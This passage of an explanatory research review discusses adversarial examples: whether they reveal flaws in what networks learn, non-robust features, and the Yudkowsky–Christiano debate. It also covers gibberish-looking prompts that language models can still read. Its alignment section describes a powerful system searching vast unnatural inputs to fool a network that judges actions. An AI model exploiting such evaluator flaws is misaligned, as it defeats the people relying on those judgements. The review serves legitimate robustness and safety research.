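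Some of the natural appearance comes from the method, since photographs also vary mostly at coarse scales. But summing enlarged grids would not by itself make one image look like a castle and another like a cat, so that information has to come from the network. Robust training is therefore not the only source of recognisable features. Part of its effect on gradients may be to suppress the fragile patterns that otherwise hide these features.

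## Whether input attacks reveal flaws in what training learned

An attacker changes only the image and leaves the weights alone, so it is not obvious that a successful attack reveals anything about what the network learned. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Standard training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile.
2. Networks do learn fragile patterns.
3. Ordinary attacks work by reversing those patterns.
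4. People did not intend the network to rely on them.

The conclusion is that an attack exposes a flaw in what the network learned. The claims about training, networks and attacks explain why the attack succeeds. The claim about people's intentions affects only whether to call the result a flaw.

### Testing the premises

The simplified loss function of Ilyas and colleagues supports the claim about training, because it depends on each feature only through its usefulness. But "any pattern" is too strong, because what a network learns also depends on its architecture, as Engstrom and colleagues accept, and on its learning method, as Li and colleagues found. The argument needs only the safer claim that standard training does not penalise a pattern for being fragile.

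Whether networks learn fragile patterns depends on whether "learn" means being sensitive to a pattern or relying on it, a distinction Engstrom and colleagues make. Suppose a network gives a large weight to a feature that fits its training set only by chance. An attacker can change the prediction by slightly altering this feature, but a second network that learned the feature from the perturbed images would fail on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on the perturbed images in D_det did not fail, so the attacked network must have been sensitive to patterns that do predict the class.

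This leaves open how much of the attacked network's accuracy came from those patterns. The network might respond to them under attack but still classify unmodified images mostly by visible shapes. The best evidence that networks rely on fragile patterns is the accuracy they lose when adversarial training discourages those patterns, although adversarial training may also generalise worse for other reasons. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton and colleagues made this comparison fairer than usual by giving their standard networks the same modern training aids as the robust ones, such as averaged weights, and searching for good settings for every network. The robust networks were still less accurate on unmodified images. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, they kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the standard networks fell to almost zero.

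The claim about attacks holds for ordinary attacks at the usual budget, but not for every attack. Crawford and colleagues found that nearly all successful attacks of that size on a standard CIFAR-10 network also affect separately trained copies. They suggest that predictive features shape the loss most during training, so the gradient an attacker follows leads towards them. Much weaker attacks often leave the copies nearly unaffected, and so do the perturbations that Nakkiran designed not to transfer.

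A standard training set contains little information about what people intend. It pairs pictures with labels, and the label "dog" is equally compatible with relying on ears, fur or a faint pattern of pixel values. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay by Davis about adversarial examples and AI safety, compares this situation to a program that passes its test suite. If the tests did not require the behaviour that people wanted, the fault is in the tests. Still, hardly anyone would want a classifier that calls an obvious dog a frog after a 3% change in brightness, so for most uses it is safe to assume that this behaviour is unintended.

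### Three meanings of "flaw"

In this argument, a flaw is a real pattern in the photographs that nobody wanted the network to use. But researchers also trace adversarial examples to learned functions that fit noise or are arbitrary where training data are scarce, and to the storage of many features in few dimensions. These causes also arise from training the weights, but they don't require a fragile pattern in the photographs.

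Nakkiran's experiment with black and white squares is a clear case of a network fitting noise. The network was robust early in training but lost that robustness when only its weights changed, with the same squares and architecture throughout.

A network can also be wrong about inputs that almost never occur in its training data, even if every label is correct. Davis describes an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues in which each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space. The spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which one the point is on. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million others. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid, and most of the axes had the wrong length. Parts of the boundary lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one.

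A short calculation shows how such a bad boundary can be so accurate. Let the classifier compute

S(x) = Σ a_i x_i²

and answer "inner" if S is below 1 and "outer" otherwise. On the inner sphere, the squares x_i² add up to 1, so S is a weighted average of the coefficients a_i. A typical point spreads its length over all the coordinates, which makes S close to the plain average of the coefficients. If this average is 0.8, S is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 0.8 × 1.69 ≈ 1.35 on the outer one, so the classifier gets both right. But suppose one coefficient is 1.3. At the point where its axis meets the inner sphere, S is also 1.3, and the classifier answers "outer". Random training points almost never fall near this place, so the data do little to correct the coefficient. The mistake does not come from a fragile pattern in the data, but the coefficient is still something that the network learned.

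The drawbacks of compressed storage come partly from design, because people choose how many dimensions each layer has. But training determines which features the network stores and how much their directions overlap. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, adversarial training reduced superposition without adding dimensions.

Calling a feature-free adversarial example a "bug" can therefore mislead, because the word suggests a defect that an engineer could repair without changing what the network has learned, but sharpness-aware minimisation makes such examples rarer by training the weights differently. The distinction between bugs and features matters more for choosing a remedy, because removing every bug would leave the fragile but useful features in place.

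### What a separate weakness would require

If a weakness were separate from training, the attack would work whatever weights the network had learned. One example would be a fault in the software that resizes images before they reach the network. Another would be a vulnerability shared by every possible classifier for a task. Salvatore and colleagues cite work on this second possibility, including *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi and colleagues, 2018).

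Suppose the two spheres are in a 500-dimensional space and a classifier is wrong on one in ten million points of the inner sphere. By a classical theorem of geometry, at least half of all points on that sphere then lie within about 0.23 of a mistake, wherever the mistakes are, because nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to any plane through its centre. An attacker can therefore move a typical point to a mistake without leaving the sphere, over a distance smaller than the gap of 0.3 between the spheres. The theorem applies to any architecture, training method and set of features.

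However, the geometric argument applies only if the classifier makes mistakes. A classifier that measures distance from the centre makes none, so moving a point around its own sphere cannot fool it. The geometry explains why rare mistakes are never far from ordinary inputs, but training causes the mistakes. The weakness would be fully separate from what training learned only if every classifier had to make mistakes close to ordinary inputs.

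The mistakes that attacks cause on photographs do not seem unavoidable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are far apart compared with the changes an attack is usually allowed to make. People also recognise the object in a picture that fools a network, so the picture must contain enough information to classify it correctly.

Other tasks may be harder to classify robustly. In the comments on Davis's essay, one reader suggests that a business plan's success may depend so erratically on its details that no smooth boundary separates good plans from bad ones, which would make a robust classifier impossible. Another replies that a boundary does not have to be smooth to exist and be learnable. Calling this adversarial vulnerability is also a problem, because a classifier is right to change its answer if a tiny change really turns a good plan into a bad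 one.

### Artefacts or knowledge that people lack

Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial vulnerability a human-centred phenomenon, because nothing in standard training favours the patterns that people see. Engstrom and colleagues likewise say their work is about human alignment, particularly whether models depend on patterns that people cannot perceive. In this view, a network that uses such patterns may be an excellent predictor that works differently from people.

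In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asks whether these patterns could be knowledge that people lack. Many birds have an extra kind of colour-detecting cell and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. A biologist who ignored these real contrasts might not understand the birds' mating displays. Buckner also discusses protein folding, where the AlphaFold network beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. He speculates that such networks may succeed by using patterns that span a whole protein and that people cannot grasp.

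A pattern that predicts well may be an artefact rather than knowledge of this kind. Buckner's example is lens flare, the streaks of light that a bright lamp can leave on a photograph. The flare helps to locate the lamp, but its appearance depends as much on the lens as on the lamp, and nobody in the room would see it. A non-robust feature could similarly help to predict the class even though its form comes from how a camera or a network processes images.

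The underlying problem is what Nelson Goodman called the new riddle of induction. Goodman defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue after it. If that time is still in the future, every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect later ones to be green. The observations alone do not justify this preference. The artificial feature f′ poses the same problem, because it agrees with a useful feature on every image file but has the opposite value between the brightness levels that files can store. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner accepts this as a practical reason to trust human categories, but points out that it does not show other categories to be worse.

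He proposes identifying artefacts by finding which design choices produce a feature, checking whether very different methods detect it, and testing whether changing it has real effects. Results from the second approach are mixed. Supervised networks with different architectures share many non-robust features, so these are unlikely to be artefacts of one design. But networks trained without labels learn largely different ones, which suggests that the features depend partly on the learning method.

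Changing pixels alone also cannot show where a pattern comes from. Clipping a dog's fur should change a faint pattern that comes from the fur, while a pattern that comes from the camera should disappear when a different camera is used.

This difference could matter a great deal in medicine. A faint pattern in a tissue image might be a sign of disease that pathologists have missed, or a trace of the scanner that a hospital uses for its sickest patients. Either would improve accuracy at that hospital, but the scanner trace would be useless or harmful elsewhere. Mouton and colleagues recommend avoiding non-robust features where conditions may change and safety and interpretability matter most, and keeping them where the only goal is accuracy under unchanged conditions. They say it is unclear whether doctors would prefer the more accurate model or the more interpretable one.

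### The debate over "weird squiggles"

If training generally produces functions with such flaws, the problem extends well beyond image classifiers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, debated this with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2018. They were discussing Christiano's plan to build safe AI systems by using trained systems to help train more capable ones.

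Yudkowsky expected whatever gradient descent learns to have "weird squiggles", meaning inputs that, like adversarial examples, look typical of the training data but get an answer nobody intended. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. He was most worried about powerful systems, because a system that searches hard for the best plan will produce unusual inputs, and some of these may be squiggles.

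Christiano replied that classifying every perturbed image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. He also thought a system only had to avoid failures from which people could never recover, not match their intentions exactly, and that it could keep a wide safety margin around those failures. Another participant objected that a system with an important job cannot treat avoiding catastrophe as a separate task, because all its reasoning bears on whether a catastrophe happens.

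Image classifiers have since improved in the way Christiano expected. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen from 44% for the 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues to almost 74%, with larger networks and far more data. But these figures measure robustness only to small changes to photographs. Yudkowsky's squiggles can be anywhere, and a great many remain farther from the data. Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks confidently assign a class to a much wider range of images than the photographs of that class cover. They warn that making AI systems behave well on every possible input may be even harder than solving adversarial examples.

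Davis is more hopeful because of the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which attacks on robust networks also changed what people saw. He thinks they suggest that better training, perhaps with more computation, could remove the squiggles, and that adversarial examples are not a reason to give up on training networks by gradient descent. But he does not conclude that alignment is easy. A network that judges whether an action looks good may be right about nearly every natural case but could still fail when another system searches an enormous number of unnatural cases for the one with the highest score.

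One commenter objected that adversarial training treats symptoms, by making a network rely less on certain features, and leaves the underlying problem in place. Experiments by Ganz and colleagues provide some evidence for this. A network trained against L2 attacks was only about half as accurate under an L-infinity attack as one trained against L-infinity attacks, so protection depends heavily on which attacks the developer anticipated. But adversarial training does more than hide weaknesses, since it also leads to perturbations in which people see a different animal.

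The same commenter raised a problem that better image classifiers would not solve. Adversarial training requires a set of changes that the attacker may make and a correct label for every changed input. With photographs, developers can assume that a small change does not alter the class, but they have no similar rule for judging whether a proposed action would be good for humanity. Asking people about every case would be slow and expensive, and people's judgements may have adversarial examples too.

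Another commenter expected larger networks to make mistakes more like people's. When an object's shape and texture suggest different classes, people go by shape 96% of the time. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters does so 87% of the time, more than any earlier model. The commenter said that adversarial examples still exist at this scale and only look less strange. The critic of adversarial training suspected that researchers had reached the 87% figure partly by deliberately correcting the bias towards texture.

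### Whether the account extends to language models

The concepts of non-robust features and perceptually aligned gradients are both hard to apply to text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can, and readers usually notice when a word is different. The closest parallel so far comes from *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). They rewrote short passages as strings that look like gibberish to people but that two language models could translate back into the original. They asked five other models questions about the passages, and the table gives the average accuracy of those five.

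| Version of the passage | Questions about invented facts | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 54% | 27% |
| Unnatural string | 80% | 54% |

Other models could also use the strings, so the strings do not depend on quirks of the two models that produced them. In this respect they resemble adversarial perturbations that transfer between models.

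Duan and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 instructions rewritten in this way, each paired with its original answer in normal language. In a test of instruction following, these models won about half of their comparisons with models trained on the readable versions. But good results after such training do not always mean that a model has learned from the strings. On one set of common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B scored 57.9% after training on unnatural instructions and 60.4% after training with the instructions left blank. The larger Llama-3-70B is better evidence of such learning, since it scored 69.3% with the unnatural instructions and 55.9% with blank ones.

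The parallel with non-robust features is loose. The strings began as the shuffled words of the original passage and keep its meaning, and people can still pick out some of the important words. The experiments show that language models can use text that people can hardly read, but the strings do not have a visible meaning that conflicts with a hidden one, as the images in D_det do.

*Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* (Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi, 2025) studied nonsense prompts that can make a continuation more likely than a sensible prompt does. In one example, a small model's loss on the words "British Army was divided" was 11.2 after the natural opening and 7.2 after a meaningless one. Small changes to such a prompt usually destroy the effect, much as random crops and flips undid Nakkiran's feature-free adversarial images. This makes the prompts look more like the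 result of an arbitrary function than like a real pattern that nobody intended. Salvatore and colleagues conjecture that exponentially many meaningless sequences lead a model to predict any given next word.

Gabrielli and colleagues also tried to make a text classifier robust by aligning its gradients. The classifier sorted product reviews into 12 classes, by language and rating, using the internal activations of a language model with fixed weights. The training rewarded gradients that pointed from one review's activations towards those of a random review in the target class. This raised accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points in each of five attack settings. When the researchers instead trained the gradients to match the review's own activations, accuracy fell in all five.

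The successful targets resemble the single photographs that Ganz and colleagues used for each image class. They may work for the same reason, by pushing the classifier towards a stable comparison with examples of each class. The result is therefore little evidence about human perception, and people cannot recognise a gradient over activations as a five-star review.

The researchers concluded that the method for images does not transfer directly to models that generate text, because a single word means little without its context and every item in the model's vocabulary would count as a separate class. For these models, they replaced the comparison of gradient directions with a task in which a small model learns to recover words of the prompt from its own gradients.
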